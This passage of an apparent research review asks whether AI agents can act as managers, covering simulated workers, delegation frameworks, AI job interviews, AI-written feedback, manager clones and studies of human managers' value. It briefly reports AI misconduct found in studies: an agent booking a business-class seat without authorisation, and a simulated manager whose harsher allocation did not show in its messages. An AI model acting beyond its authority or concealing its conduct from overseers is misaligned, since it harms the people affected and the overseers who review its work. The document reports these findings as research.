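Ahmed and Khalil then built a simulation of the first two shifts, in which a language model played the workers, the shops and the city. They ran it with and without a one-page note, supposedly from a previous manager, that listed where to buy parts and who could wire them.

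| Manager | Lamps without the note | Lamps with the note |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.0 | 9.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.2 | 4.6 |

They wrote the note around Sol's mistakes, which probably explains part of its larger gain. Even so, a single page made a very large difference. This weakens the argument from local information in one respect, because much of what an experienced manager knows may fit on a page. But somebody has to learn it first, and the model was poor at that. It also had the facts it needed about the phone stands, but in the simulation it turned some down because it compared their price with an electrical part's instead of with its budget.

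### Workers who do not push back

Managing a real project, like the one in Cairo, tests a model better than managing a simulated one, but it is slow and hard to repeat, so most research uses simulated workers. Simulated workers tend to be too easy to manage. When Ahmed and Khalil used the language model to generate the workers' mistakes, it generated only small ones, such as late reports, so they had to use a program that drew mistakes at random, at about the rate of the real workers. In an early version of the simulation, a lamp design also worked every time, even though the agent had never tested it.

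The best evidence on the gap between real and simulated people concerns customers. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people playing customers of an airline or a shop with 31 language models in the same role. The models were more cooperative, gave all their information early and showed little real frustration. When the agent serving them made a mistake, the models quietly tried something else, whereas people pushed back. The agent succeeded more often with simulated customers than with people. On a scale of similarity to people, the best model scored 76 and people scored about 93. More capable models were not reliably more lifelike.

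*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated customers made an agent look better than it was on moderately difficult tasks and worse on the hardest ones. Its success rate also varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Researchers therefore cannot correct for these errors by subtracting the same amount from every score.

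Employees have more reasons and more time to be difficult than customers do. Tom may agree to check the text by tomorrow if somebody takes him off Friday's meeting. He may resent taking orders from software and do only what it asks. He may also hide a late start, which was enough to reverse the agent's best choice in the worked example.

Simulated workers seem to hide very little. *Language–Action Decoupling* (Zhang, Febbo and Saini, 2026) simulated a small trading firm in which Llama-3.3, an older model, played every role. Two traders reported their positions to a manager, who could not check the reports and divided money between the traders partly on that basis. The traders misreported in only 4 of 1,200 decisions. Real traders with money at stake would surely be tempted to lie more often, although the experiment did not establish that lying would have benefited the simulated ones. When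 the founder's instructions tied money to performance, the manager divided it more unequally, but explicit threats to take money away still appeared in only 0.3% of its messages, so a firm that read only the messages would have missed the change.

MA-Gym also leaves out how management affects staff over time. Its designers chose in advance when workers leave, so an analyst leaves the airline project about 45 steps in, however the manager has treated her. In a real firm, bad management is one of the reasons people leave, but an agent that wore out its staff to finish a simulated project would lose nothing by it. Research on how employees behave towards an AI manager over months has to come from places like Andon Market, a shop whose staff report to an AI agent.

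### How an AI should delegate

Several researchers have proposed rules for what a manager agent should hand over, to whom and with how much supervision. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind make the broadest proposal in *Intelligent AI Delegation*. They argue that besides splitting up a task, the delegator has to pass on authority, make clear who is responsible, and have grounds for trusting whoever takes the work.

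They list features of a task that should decide how this happens. Two of the most useful are verifiability, or how easy the result is to check, and reversibility, or whether the task's effects can be undone. The design agent can redo a layout in minutes, so the manager agent can let it try, but printing 5,000 copies is irreversible, and a person should probably approve it. Other features, such as subjectivity and dependence on context, resemble the test for quantifiable tasks. Two people would interpret the goal of a subjective task differently, and a highly contextual task depends on facts that may not be recorded.

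Tomašev and colleagues also borrow ideas from research on human organisations. An authority gradient, a term from aviation, is a gap in rank or experience so wide that it interferes with communication. A senior person leaves out details that seem obvious, and a junior one is reluctant to ask. An AI worker may have the same problem, because models tend to go along with instructions. The zone of indifference is the range of orders that a subordinate carries out without thinking about them. If agents pass a slightly wrong instruction down a chain, each may comply and the error reaches the end. Tomašev and colleagues propose building agents that stop and question an instruction when the context makes it ambiguous, even if nothing in it is forbidden. In Cairo, a human worker did something similar. On the last afternoon, after the agent had stopped responding, the worker proposed leaving for the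 delivery address without waiting for an order.

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *HAS-Bench*, varied how much say a human had over an agent's work. Treating the human as an equal partner recovered up to 65.4% of the tasks that the agent failed on its own. In one example, an agent working alone rebooked a passenger in business class without authorisation, but an agent that asked about the cabin correctly booked economy. Giving the human still more control led to the same booking but took 50% more turns. Across the benchmark, extra human authority brought diminishing returns and sometimes worse results.

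*Human Tool* (Tang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) goes furthest in putting the AI in charge. The system runs the whole task and calls on a person, as it would call on software, when it needs a skill, a private fact or a permission that only the person has. Tang and colleagues tested it with 32 people who planned trips or outlined stories. They report better results than with an ordinary assistant, and less effort for the person where the AI was the stronger partner. The system relied on an older model, GPT-4o, and each task lasted 15 minutes. The participants were also working on their own trip or story, and it is much easier to accept a machine's instructions there than when doing a share of somebody else's project. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that people, unlike software, refuse, negotiate and answer late.

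A project can also go well for the client and badly for the people who worked on it. Tomašev and colleagues point out that software that assigns work in ride-hailing and logistics has been linked to stress and health risks, and that delegation from AI to people does not yet take workers' welfare into account. Masters and colleagues worry that a manager agent might give the interesting tasks to other agents and the tedious ones to people. They would make fairness part of the agent's goal, for instance by requiring it to divide the work so that nobody would prefer a colleague's share. They also warn that the person named on a task may be blamed when the project fails. A full log of the agent's instructions could protect Tom from that if he is allowed to read it.

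## Interviewing applicants and giving feedback

Researchers have tested AI on real applicants and employees to see whether it can interview people for jobs and tell staff how to improve, two tasks that many managers regard as personal. The results suggest that software can take over some of a manager's conversations as well as the work with figures. In the main studies, though, these tasks were already fairly easy to measure because the employers recorded the conversations, wrote down what a good one contained, and could count the outcomes within weeks.

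### Seventy thousand job applications

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) describes an experiment at PSG Global Solutions, a company that recruits staff for other firms. Between March and June 2025, PSG received 70,884 applications for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. The experiment randomly assigned the 67,056 eligible applications to three groups. Human recruiters interviewed the first group (13,557 applications), an AI voice agent interviewed the second (40,103), and applicants in the third (13,396) could choose either.

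Recruiters and the AI followed the same interview guide, which covered up to 14 topics, such as the commute, work experience and career goals, and both could ask follow-up questions. The AI told applicants at the start that it was an AI and that a human would make the decision. After the interview, applicants took a test of language and reasoning. A recruiter then reviewed the interview and the test scores and decided whether to offer a job.

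The table converts the results for the first two groups to a common base of 1,000 applications.

| Per 1,000 applications | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 87 | 97 |
| Accepted it | 81 | 90 |
| Started the job | 56 | 66 |
| Still employed after a month | 46 | 54 |

Applicants whom the AI interviewed were 12% more likely to get an offer and 17% more likely to still be in the job a month after starting. In a survey, 61% of recruiters had predicted that the AI's interviews would be worse, and only 13% had predicted better retention.

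The last two rows show that the gain came from the AI finding more people who went on to start work. In both groups, 82% of those who started were still there a month later. A later version of *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) adds that the starters in the AI group were no less productive.

The transcripts suggest why. Half of the AI's interviews covered at least ten topics, compared with a quarter of the recruiters'. Recruiters more often ended interviews early because the applicant failed a requirement. Applicants interviewed by the AI also talked in ways associated with job offers in the human interviews, such as exchanging more turns with the interviewer. In the later version, Jabarian and Henkel argue that the AI's advantage is consistency, because when dozens of recruiters each conduct hundreds of interviews, differences between recruiters make differences between applicants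 harder to see.

The recruiters knew which interviews the AI had conducted, so they may have been more generous to its applicants. They gave these applicants higher scores on average, mostly by awarding a middling score where they might have given a low one. But if they had only lowered their standards, the extra hires should have left sooner on average, and they did not. A month is a short time to judge this, but turnover in the industry is so high that many bad matches would show by then.

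The AI broke down in 7% of its interviews, and in another 5% the applicant refused to keep talking to a machine. It also didn't speed up hiring. Among people who applied remotely and went on to start work, the median wait for an interview fell from about half a day to a third of a day, but the wait from interview to offer rose from 2.6 days to 6.7. Recruiters had to catch up on interviews they hadn't conducted, a delay much like the one in code review.

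The savings from using an AI interviewer depend on wages. Jabarian and Henkel put the cost of an interview at about $2.48 for a human in a low-wage country and $1.30 for a cheap AI agent. If set-up costs $10,000, an employer recovers that money after 10,000 / (2.48 − 1.30) ≈ 8,475 interviews. In a high-wage country, where they assume a human interview costs $6.37, it takes 1,972. These are stylised estimates based partly on list prices, and a café manager who hires six people a year would never do that many interviews.

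After the study ended, Jabarian became an unpaid adviser to the recruitment firm. The researchers had registered the experiment in advance, which limits how much anyone could have influenced the results.

A second field experiment, *Better Together* (2025), also found benefits. Among 36,862 applicants, AI interviews raised the share of candidates who passed the final round by 20 percentage points. The study does not show whether senior or non-technical jobs would see similar gains. Jabarian thinks voice AI currently suits structured jobs with many applicants, according to *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, an article from the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business.

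### Applicants who chose the machine

Of the applicants who could choose, 78% picked the AI. Convenience probably explains much of this, because the AI could interview them immediately. The procedure may also have favoured the AI, which phoned applicants who hadn't decided, explained how it worked and then asked for their choice. But even at the recruitment centres, where a recruiter asked applicants to choose, 69% picked the AI.

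Applicants had similar opinions of AI and human interviews. Asked on a ten-point scale how likely they were to recommend the firm, they averaged 8.97 after an AI interview and 8.84 after a human one. They found the AI less natural, but fewer reported gender discrimination (3.3%, against 6.0% after a human interview). Only 14% of those who received the survey completed it, so offer acceptance rates are stronger evidence. Applicants accepted 92.1% of offers after an AI interview and 93.6% after a human one, a difference that could be due to chance.

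People who chose the AI scored lower on both tests than people who chose a recruiter. An employer could therefore draw conclusions about applicants from their choice and use it against them. Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi modelled this with data from the same experiment, as Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* explains. If firms ignore the choice, they hire more people, including more poor matches, and workers gain at the firms' expense. If firms take it into account, weaker applicants do worse than if the firm had assigned interviewers at random.

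### Managers who overrule the test

Even if an AI can hold the interview, the manager still decides whom to hire, and older evidence suggests that managers often decide badly. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. Workers hired with the test stayed about 15% longer than those hired without it. Managers could still hire against the test's recommendation.

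A manager who prefers a weaker scorer may have noticed something the test missed, such as a talent for calming angry customers, or may just have liked the applicant. If managers overrule the test because they know more, those who do it often should end up with better staff than managers who face similar applicants and follow the test. Hoffman and colleagues found that they ended up with worse staff, which suggests that bias or poor judgement lay behind many of the exceptions.

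This finding is an average, so some of the exceptions may have been right. The measure of quality was how long people stayed, and a manager might sensibly prefer a brilliant salesperson who leaves after a year. But in jobs where training is expensive and people leave quickly, the finding weakens the case for giving managers the final say because of their feel for people. The evidence on shop managers' overrides is more favorable to managers, since some of those overrides helped.

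It also suggests another reading of the interview experiment. When the AI had done the interviewing, recruiters relied less on the interview score and more on the language test. Among applicants who came to a recruitment centre, a typical step up in interview score raised the chance of an offer by about 10 percentage points when a recruiter had done the interview, and by about 7 when the AI had. If personal impressions mislead recruiters as they seem to have misled the managers in the older study, part of the AI's benefit may have come from keeping the recruiter out of the interview.

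Neither study offers much evidence about a ward manager choosing one of four nurses. She will work with the new nurse every day, and she knows that the night team needs somebody patient. PSG's recruiters, who were filling jobs at 43 client accounts, had little of this local information.

### The same feedback under two names

Before language models became common, *The Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback* (Tong, Jia and colleagues, 2021) reported an unusually clean test of AI in a manager's role. At the call centre of a large Asian financial company, staff phoned people who were late with loan payments. Managers listened to some of the calls and emailed each employee about mistakes and better things to say. The company also had an AI system that could do this by transcribing calls, comparing them with good practice and suggesting alternative wording.

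The experiment lasted a month and involved 265 new employees. The company varied who wrote the feedback and, separately, who the employees believed had written it, which created four groups. One group received the AI's feedback attributed to a manager, and another received a manager's feedback attributed to the AI. The AI could have reviewed every call, but the company limited it to five calls per employee a day, the same as the managers, so that only the quality of the feedback differed. The table shows the average amount an employee collected per day, in local currency.

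| | Employees believed a manager wrote it | Employees believed an AI wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrote the feedback | 11,882 | 11,212 |
| Manager wrote the feedback | 10,489 | 9,994 |

Comparing the rows gives the effect of the feedback itself. Employees who received the AI's feedback collected 12.9% more, averaged across the two columns. Comparing the columns gives the effect of the label. Employees who believed the feedback came from an AI collected 5.4% less, whether or not it did.

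A firm that switches to AI feedback and tells employees so moves from the bottom left of the table to the top right, from 10,489 to 11,212, a gain of 6.9%. If it lies and signs the AI's feedback with a manager's title, the gain is 13.3%, so at this company disclosure cut the benefit by about half.

The AI's emails pointed out about 24 mistakes, compared with 11 in the managers' emails, and gave more suggestions for each. Employees also corrected more of the mistakes the AI identified, though its longer list gave them more to correct. The money collected is the better measure because it doesn't depend on who counted the mistakes. In a survey afterwards, employees who believed an AI had assessed them trusted the feedback less and worried more about losing their jobs to AI. Tong and colleagues think both reactions made people learn less, but their evidence for this is only suggestive.

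They also found that the label did less harm among employees who had been at the company longer, and they recommend AI feedback for veterans and human managers for novices. That recommendation goes well beyond the data, because everyone in the experiment was on probation and had been at the company for only one to seven months.

The job also suits software unusually well, because each call follows a script and each day's results can be measured in money. The managers were specialists who only gave feedback, and the emails did not name them, so employees who trusted "a manager in the quality control department" more than an AI did not know who that manager was. It is unknown whether a boss they knew and liked would have widened the gap, or a boss they disliked would have closed it.

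### Newer tests of feedback and coaching

People who have had access to language models for years still care what they are told about how feedback was produced. Marót, Palcsó and Szabó (2026), in *Source matters, AI anxiety less so*, asked 192 Hungarian employees to imagine receiving a performance review. Everyone read the same text, which praised their reliability with deadlines and asked them to pay more attention to joint discussions, but the description of how the supervisor had produced it varied.

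| How the supervisor produced the text | Reaction |
|---|---|
| Wrote it personally | More favourable than to AI text |
| Wrote it, then had an AI refine it | About the same as to fully human text |
| Had an AI write it, then reviewed it | Generally in between |
| Sent the AI's text unchanged | Less favourable on mood, motivation and the relationship |

The two mixed cases are the most useful for managers. Employees seem to mind little if software improves the wording of a judgement that the manager made, but they mind more if the judgement starts with the software. The evidence is weaker than a field experiment would provide, because the participants imagined both the supervisor and their own reactions, and the researchers recruited some of them through their own contacts. It confirms that the label effect exists but cannot show whether anybody would work less well.

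People have mixed opinions of feedback they know comes from an AI. *tAIfa* (2025) describes an AI agent that gives feedback to teams. Most participants were neutral on whether it was better than a human manager. Some liked getting quick, unemotional comments, while two called the feedback "monotonous" or "unkind".

Comparing an AI with an attentive manager may also overstate how much feedback employees currently get, because managers are often too busy to give any. *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (2026) studied this problem at a university. Over a semester with four written assignments, some teaching assistants received an AI draft of comments after they had finished grading. They could edit the draft, send it as it was or ignore it, and commenting was optional. The drafts increased the amount of feedback students received. Feedback sent this way still carries a person's name, and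 if the teaching assistant rewrites the draft, it also reflects some of their judgement.

Software can also coach managers and leave the conversation to them. In *How Managers Perceive AI-Assisted Conversational Training for Workplace Communication* (2025), managers practised with an AI that played an employee while an AI coach commented. They wanted detailed comments on their tone, and an exchange with the coach instead of a single verdict. The study collected managers' opinions of the tool, so it doesn't show whether their staff would have noticed any improvement.

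In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025), people played a computer game while either another participant or an algorithm rated their progress and so set their pay. Human managers paid an average of 29 cents a round, while an algorithm that followed fixed rules paid 18 cents. The workers under that algorithm showed no sign of lower motivation, which suggests that people don't always resent being judged by a machine. A short game is a poor model of a career, because players don't rely on the pay for rent or compare it with a colleague's salary. Still, the result should worry employees more than managers, because if people accept a low rating more quietly from software, a firm has a reason to let software deliver it.

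### The argument from legitimacy

Someone who thinks managers are hard to replace can accept all these results and still object that an AI could produce exactly the right words and fail, because how people take criticism, praise or a settlement depends partly on who gives it. On this view, people accept criticism more easily from someone who has watched the work, value praise more when giving it took some of the manager's attention, and abide by a ruling on a quarrel because the manager has the standing to make it.

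Marót and colleagues directly support the argument, since their participants reacted differently to identical words. The call-centre experiment also supports it but shows its limits. The label lowered performance by 5.4%, while better content raised it by 12.9%. For this scripted work with a daily score, legitimacy mattered, but less than good advice.

Job interviews fit the argument less well. Applicants cared little whether a person or an AI asked the questions. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) summarises an established theory that helps to explain this. In this theory, applicants judge fairness by whether the questions relate to the job, whether they have a chance to show what they can do, and whether the process is consistent, respectful and explained. An AI that covers more topics and treats everyone alike can meet most of these conditions.

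But PSG's applicants knew that a person would decide, so the experiment does not show how applicants would react to an AI that makes the final decision, as the agent in charge of Andon Market has done. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* also reports two studies in which applicants thought better of an organisation if a human manager reviewed their case after an AI had rejected them. They may have believed that the manager would catch errors, or felt that a rejection should come from someone who could answer for it. A more accurate AI would address only the first of these concerns.

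### Clones of the boss

An AI might gain some legitimacy by imitating a particular manager. In *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied what people think of manager clones, AI agents that imitate a specific manager's voice, style and decisions. In 2025 they held six workshops with 13 managers and 10 workers, and asked each person to write and discuss a story about a workplace with such clones. The participants accepted some uses and rejected others.

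| Use of a clone | Reaction |
|---|---|
| Approving invoices, leave and timesheets | Widely welcome |
| Standing in for an absent manager at a large meeting | Mostly welcome |
| Answering routine questions and referring harder ones to the manager | Welcome within clear limits |
| Introducing new staff to the company | Disputed: a vice-president called it repetitive, a junior worker wanted a person |
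| One-to-one meetings | Workers objected |
| Conversations that need emotional intelligence | A worker wanted the real manager |

The workers objected because of what they would infer from the manager's absence, so the list does not follow technical difficulty. A clone with access to the right files could probably run a weekly one-to-one about as well as it could answer questions about a project. One worker said it would make them feel "unworthy of their manager's time", and asked why he should respect a manager who couldn't be bothered to work with him.

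Some also had a practical reason that the argument from legitimacy tends to leave out. A junior programmer said that weekly updates and casual chat were her chance to make the impression on her boss that she needed for a promotion. She wanted access to a person with power over her career as much as she wanted good advice. A clone could record her achievements, but it is unclear how much her manager would remember from reading a summary.

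Participants expected to trust a manager's clone if they already trusted the manager. Hu and colleagues call this borrowed credibility and stress that it is fragile. Workers might not know whether a message came from the manager or the clone. One manager imagined returning to find himself blamed for things the clone had said, while a worker expected to be blamed if its advice backfired. The study recorded the hopes and fears of 23 people, most of them young, about systems that few had used. It is good evidence of what they would object to, but weak evidence of how they would behave after a month with a clone.

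Workshop participants also discussed mediation, which does not seem to have been tested in field experiments as interviews and feedback have. One participant hoped that clones would give workers a safer way to raise concerns with a manager. Another imagined using one to make her message calmer when she was afraid of losing her temper. In a third story, the agent offered to pass on a worker's request for her, but told her that although this might work better, she would lose the practice of speaking up. One manager feared that such go-betweens would distance workers and managers from each other and hurt both.

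The quarrel between the two analysts over credit is a harder problem than communication between a worker and a boss. If trust in the manager carries over to the clone, distrust probably does too, and an analyst who suspects the manager of having a favourite will expect the clone to have the same one. A neutral AI would avoid that problem, but it would have no standing with either analyst. It could help them phrase their complaints, but moving one of them to another team would still require someone with authority.

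### Whether the aversion fades

None of the call-centre employees had received feedback from an AI before, so some of their distrust may have been unfamiliarity. AI is no longer new in hiring. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), an online experiment with 1,919 participants, 75% reported that an AI had already evaluated them, though people who take paid online surveys may encounter such systems more often than others do.

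General distrust of AI predicts rather little about how people react to AI interviewers and feedback. At PSG, 77% of the surveyed applicants who expected AI to affect them well at work chose the AI interviewer, as did 65% of those who expected it to affect them badly. Marót and colleagues found that anxiety about AI made only a limited difference to reactions to feedback. This suggests that unease about a new technology doesn't cause the whole penalty, because anxious people would then have reacted much worse than others.

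The call-centre survey found two worries, doubt about the quality of the feedback and fear of being replaced. The doubt should shrink as people see that the advice works, but the fear may grow, because an AI that gives excellent advice on a call is closer to being able to make the call itself. Workers who think that a clone at their one-to-one means the manager has no time for them have a different complaint, which a better clone would not fix.

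Familiarity with generated messages could also harm managers who write their own. Once employees know that a manager can produce a thoughtful paragraph in seconds, they may doubt one that took him half an hour. Some participants in the clone workshops already worried about being unable to tell the difference. Praise given in person would then become more valuable, but it takes the manager longer than sending an email.

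No study has yet followed the same employees through a year of openly AI-written feedback. A company could run one by repeating the call-centre design without the deception. It would give some staff feedback from AI and others feedback from a manager, label both truthfully, and compare the gap between the two groups in the first month with the gap in the twelfth.

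## What good managers add: matching people to jobs and keeping them

A month was long enough to test the AI's feedback because a call-centre employee who gets good advice can collect more money the next day. But some of what managers do takes years to show results. A manager may notice that someone in customer service thinks like a logistics planner and recommend her for a transfer, but the firm will not know whether this was a good idea until she has settled into the new job. Economists have used long personnel records to measure what such decisions are worth, and so what a firm loses when a good manager leaves.

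### Fast-promoted managers in a multinational

The most detailed evidence comes from *Making the Invisible Hand Visible* (Minni, 2025), which uses records from 2011 to 2021 on more than 200,000 white-collar workers and 30,000 managers at a consumer goods company with offices in more than 100 countries.

Minni classified managers by the firm's opinion of them before they met the team, because using the staff's performance both to identify good managers and to show that they help would be circular. Managers who had reached their first management post by age 30 counted as "high-flyers". They made up 26.2% of the total, and Minni called the rest "low-flyers".

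This is a crude measure. The company shared only ten-year age bands, so Minni had to estimate many of the ages, and some people win early promotion through ambition or luck. But high-flyers later got better performance ratings, and their staff rated their leadership higher in anonymous feedback. Moving the cut-off to 28 or 32 barely changed the results. Sorting some managers into the wrong group would tend to make the difference between the groups look smaller than it is.

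The company moves its middle managers sideways between teams, for about two years at a time, to broaden their experience. Executives and personnel staff told Minni that the order of these moves had nothing to do with who was in the teams. The records support this. A team's past performance did not predict which kind of manager it would get next, so whether workers got a high-flyer was close to a matter of luck.

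Minni compared teams whose manager changed from a low-flyer to a high-flyer with teams that went from one low-flyer to another. Suppose average pay starts at €40,000 in both teams and seven years later is €56,500 in the team that got a high-flyer and €50,000 in the other. The change of manager and ordinary pay rises account for the €10,000 increase that both teams had, so the remaining €6,500, or 13% of €50,000, is the effect of the better manager. Minni's estimate for pay at the company is also 13%, from a sample of 29,423 workers.

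| Outcome for the workers | Effect of gaining a high-flyer | Time since the change |
|---|---|---|
| Sideways moves to other jobs in the firm | 40% more | 7 years |
| Pay, including bonus | 13% higher | 7 years |
| Promotions into management | 31% more | 7 years |
| Sales results, field sales staff only | About 16% higher | 3 years |
| Resignations and layoffs | No detectable difference | Up to 5 years |

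The 40% increase amounts to only one extra move for every ten workers, and the 31% increase to one extra promotion for every fifty. The sales result covers just 5,604 people and narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. It still matters because higher pay alone might only mean that high-flyers were generous with raises.

Minni (2024), in a draft of the same paper, estimated the gain in pay at 30%, more than twice the current figure. Because the estimate changed so much, the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size.

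### What remains after the manager leaves

Minni also looked at workers who lost a high-flyer manager. Over the next five years, those who then got a low-flyer did about as well as those who got another high-flyer. So a good manager's influence seems to last, and having one such manager in a career may be enough.

Minni concludes that high-flyers mainly helped people find jobs that suited them, which a weaker successor could not undo. If high-flyers had mainly motivated people or checked their work, the benefit should have faded once they left. Minni estimates that sideways moves explain 64% of the effect on pay grades, but the calculation needs strong assumptions and leaves out people whose manager rightly advised them to stay where they were.

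In data on about 600 managers, high-flyers spent 19% more time in one-to-one meetings with their staff than other managers did, or about 38 extra minutes a week. In interviews, workers described how good managers used what they learned. One manager noticed during a routine presentation that an employee was interested in graphic design, and later arranged for the employee to lead the design work on a campaign. The gains were larger when manager and worker shared an office, and in offices with a greater variety of jobs. Workers were no more likely to move to places where the manager had old colleagues, which is evidence against favouritism.

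When a good manager leaves this company, the current team may lose very little. The people who lose are those the manager would have led next, and they will never know which jobs they might have moved to. A firm that cut its best managers could therefore see no damage for several years.

However, the study compares better and worse human managers, and even the low-flyers held one-to-one meetings and recommended people for jobs. Replacing all managers with software could have a larger or smaller effect than replacing a high-flyer with a low-flyer. The study also covers a single firm, which has almost 1,000 job titles at its lowest white-collar level and so has unusual scope for moving people around.

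### Bosses whose influence fades

Good managers matter in a different way when everyone does the same job. *The Value of Bosses* (Lazear, Shaw and Stanton, 2012) uses daily data from a large service company where a computer timed each customer transaction. The data cover 23,878 workers under 1,940 bosses between 2006 and 2010. Workers changed bosses several times a year, so the researchers could compare the same person's speed under different bosses.

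The average worker handled 10.3 transactions an hour. Replacing a boss in the bottom tenth with one better than 90% of the others added about 12 transactions an hour to a whole team's output, slightly more than hiring a tenth worker for a team of nine. Replacing the same boss with one in the middle of the range added about 6.

Workers lost most of this gain after moving to another boss. About 35% of a boss's particular effect remained six months after the move, and about 26% after a year. The bosses at this company taught and motivated people and mostly did not hire or assign tasks. Encouragement may wear off sooner than the benefits of a suitable job, which would explain why the benefits lasted at Minni's multinational. The 35% and 26% figures cover only the ways in which bosses differed, so they would not include any lasting skills that every boss taught equally well.

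A firm like this one loses most of a good boss's contribution within months, but it can measure the loss because a computer scores the work every day. The call-centre experiment used AI feedback for this part of management, which suits software because the work is scored this way.

The company had the scores but did not use them well. Lazear and colleagues calculated that better bosses should have larger teams, yet found almost no relationship between a boss's quality and team size. Pairing the best bosses with the best workers would also have raised output, but by less than 1%. An ordinary optimiser could make both changes if somebody at the company decided to reorganise based on bosses' scores.

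### Keeping people

Lazear and colleagues also found that better bosses kept more of their staff. Workers were 12% less likely to leave at any given time under a boss one standard deviation above average, or better than about 84% of bosses. If 40 of every 100 workers would leave within a year under an average boss, about 36 would leave under the better one. Each avoided departure saves the employer the cost of finding and training a replacement.

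Hoffman and Tadelis (2021), in *People Management Skills, Employee Attrition, and Manager Rewards*, used survey responses from a large high-tech firm to score how well managers dealt with their staff, then compared the scores with personnel records. Managers with better scores lost markedly fewer people. The pattern held when they looked separately at new recruits and at workers who switched managers, which suggests that good managers did not simply happen to get contented teams. The same skills did not consistently improve other outcomes, so a manager can be good at keeping people without making them noticeably more productive.

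The high-flyers in Minni's study had no effect on resignations. The studies may disagree because they measured different things, since one firm's idea of a promising young manager may not match what employees value in a boss. Staff at the multinational also stayed for 8.5 years on average and could get out of a bad fit by changing jobs within the firm.

Departures are the easiest result in these studies to score, because personnel systems record the date of each one. A firm can therefore check within months whether a model correctly predicted who would leave. Persuading someone to stay takes more than a prediction. If an employee wants to leave because her work bores her, she needs a different job, and a manager can't tell which one from a forecast that she has a 60% chance of leaving by June.

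Paying managers to keep their teams together could even do harm, for the same reason as the multitask problem in the warehouse. Most of the extra moves that Minni's high-flyers brought about took people out of their teams. These managers would score lower on team retention than colleagues who kept a talented employee by not mentioning the vacancy in logistics.

### The argument from delayed results

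One of the better arguments that managers are hard to replace is that software cannot learn from its mistakes if nobody can identify them. When a manager recommends a job for somebody, the evidence is partly an impression of that person, the benefit comes years later, and nothing at the time shows whether the recommendation was right.

In the multinational's records, workers who got a high-flyer as their manager did not move jobs noticeably more often until about five quarters later, and the gap kept growing for five years. By then the manager had usually been gone from the team for three years. Even a firm that waited that long could not tell whether a particular transfer had helped, because it would never see how the worker would have done in the old job.

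A single team's results would also be weak evidence of a manager's effect on transfers. The average team at the company has five people, so if a high-flyer causes one extra move per ten workers over seven years, that is half a move per team. Any manager's team could have one transfer more or fewer by chance, which is why Minni needed tens of thousands of workers to detect the effect.

Human managers face the same difficulty, which weakens the argument. A manager who recommended the wrong job for somebody in 2019 may never have found out, so long experience of recommending people doesn't guarantee doing it well. The company reviews how managers develop their staff, but only once a year and through written opinions from superiors and subordinates. Firms trust managers with these decisions without checking the results very closely.

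A manager with a wrong idea about who belongs in sales misplaces a few people, but a single model advising all of the multinational's 60,000 white-collar staff would repeat its mistake across the company. There would also be no other managers with different ideas to compare it with.

### What a model could learn from old careers

The software may not have to wait seven years, because large firms already have decades of careers on file. Minni's data alone contain ten million monthly records of who held which job, at what pay and under which manager. A model could search such records for people who resembled today's customer service staff and identify the jobs in which they did well.

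*The Matching Between Workers And Jobs Explains Productivity Differentials Across Firms* (Naked Capitalism, 2022) is a column by researchers who built a model that learns to match people to jobs. They trained it on how firms that seemed to place their staff well assigned people to jobs, then used it to predict the most suitable job for each employee elsewhere. They checked whether people whose jobs matched the prediction had better-paid careers, and whether firms with more such people performed better. Their work supports the view that software can learn some of the skill of matching from records. But they used the model to measure how well firms place people, which is a weaker test than moving people on its advice and seeing how they do.

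A rule learned this way imitates the managers of well-run firms. It could be very useful to a badly run firm, but the best firms would gain less. The rule also depends on good managers continuing to make the decisions it learns from, at least until the firm has other evidence about who suits which job.

Old records can also mislead a model because they show only the moves that managers chose to make. Suppose 1,000 people in customer service look identical on paper, and 200 of them would do well in logistics. Managers who know them pick 100 for a transfer, and 70 of those do well. A model trained on the transfers would predict a 70% success rate for anyone with the same file, but only 130 of the 900 people who weren't picked, or about 14%, would succeed. The managers' picks did better because the managers knew something about them that wasn't in the personnel files.

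Software might match people to jobs better if it had more information about them. Employees at the multinational can list their skills on an internal platform, and a language model could add interests they mention in meetings, such as graphic design. But an employee may not want such remarks stored, just as they may not want a record of why they want Fridays off.

Firms can also let workers try jobs out. Since 2018 the company has let staff apply for short projects outside their own team, typically one or two days a week for one to six months. These trials give the worker and the firm some evidence about a match in months instead of years, and a bad match does little harm. Software could suggest projects and learn from the results, and a firm could offer some projects at random so that the data don't come only from managers' choices.

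Even so, listing opportunities was not enough at this company. Everyone had access to the same platform, but workers who had gained a high-flyer manager applied for about 50% more of the projects than those who had gained another low-flyer. Some people apparently need someone to suggest that they look. An AI might be able to make such suggestions, which would at least reach staff whose managers never make any. Minni suggests future research on whether AI predictions can replace or complement managers' skill in matching.

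### Testing managers in the laboratory

If good managers make such a difference, it would help to identify them before they have a team. Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues (2026), in *How do you identify a good manager?*, did this with an experiment that randomly assigned managers to several teams in turn and compared each team's result with what its members' individual skills would predict.

Suppose three people's individual test scores predict a team score of 36, but they score 40 with a certain manager. A single result could be luck, but if her next few teams also beat their predicted scores, the extra points are probably due to her. This method avoids the long wait in Minni's study because the researchers choose a task that produces a score immediately.

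An earlier version, *How Do You Find a Good Manager?* (2024), reports that good managers had about twice as much impact on a team as good workers. People who nominated themselves to manage did worse than people chosen by lottery, partly because they overestimated their own social skills. Fluid intelligence (the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems) and skill at economic decisions (roughly, putting limited resources where they add most) predicted who managed well, but age, gender and ethnicity did not.

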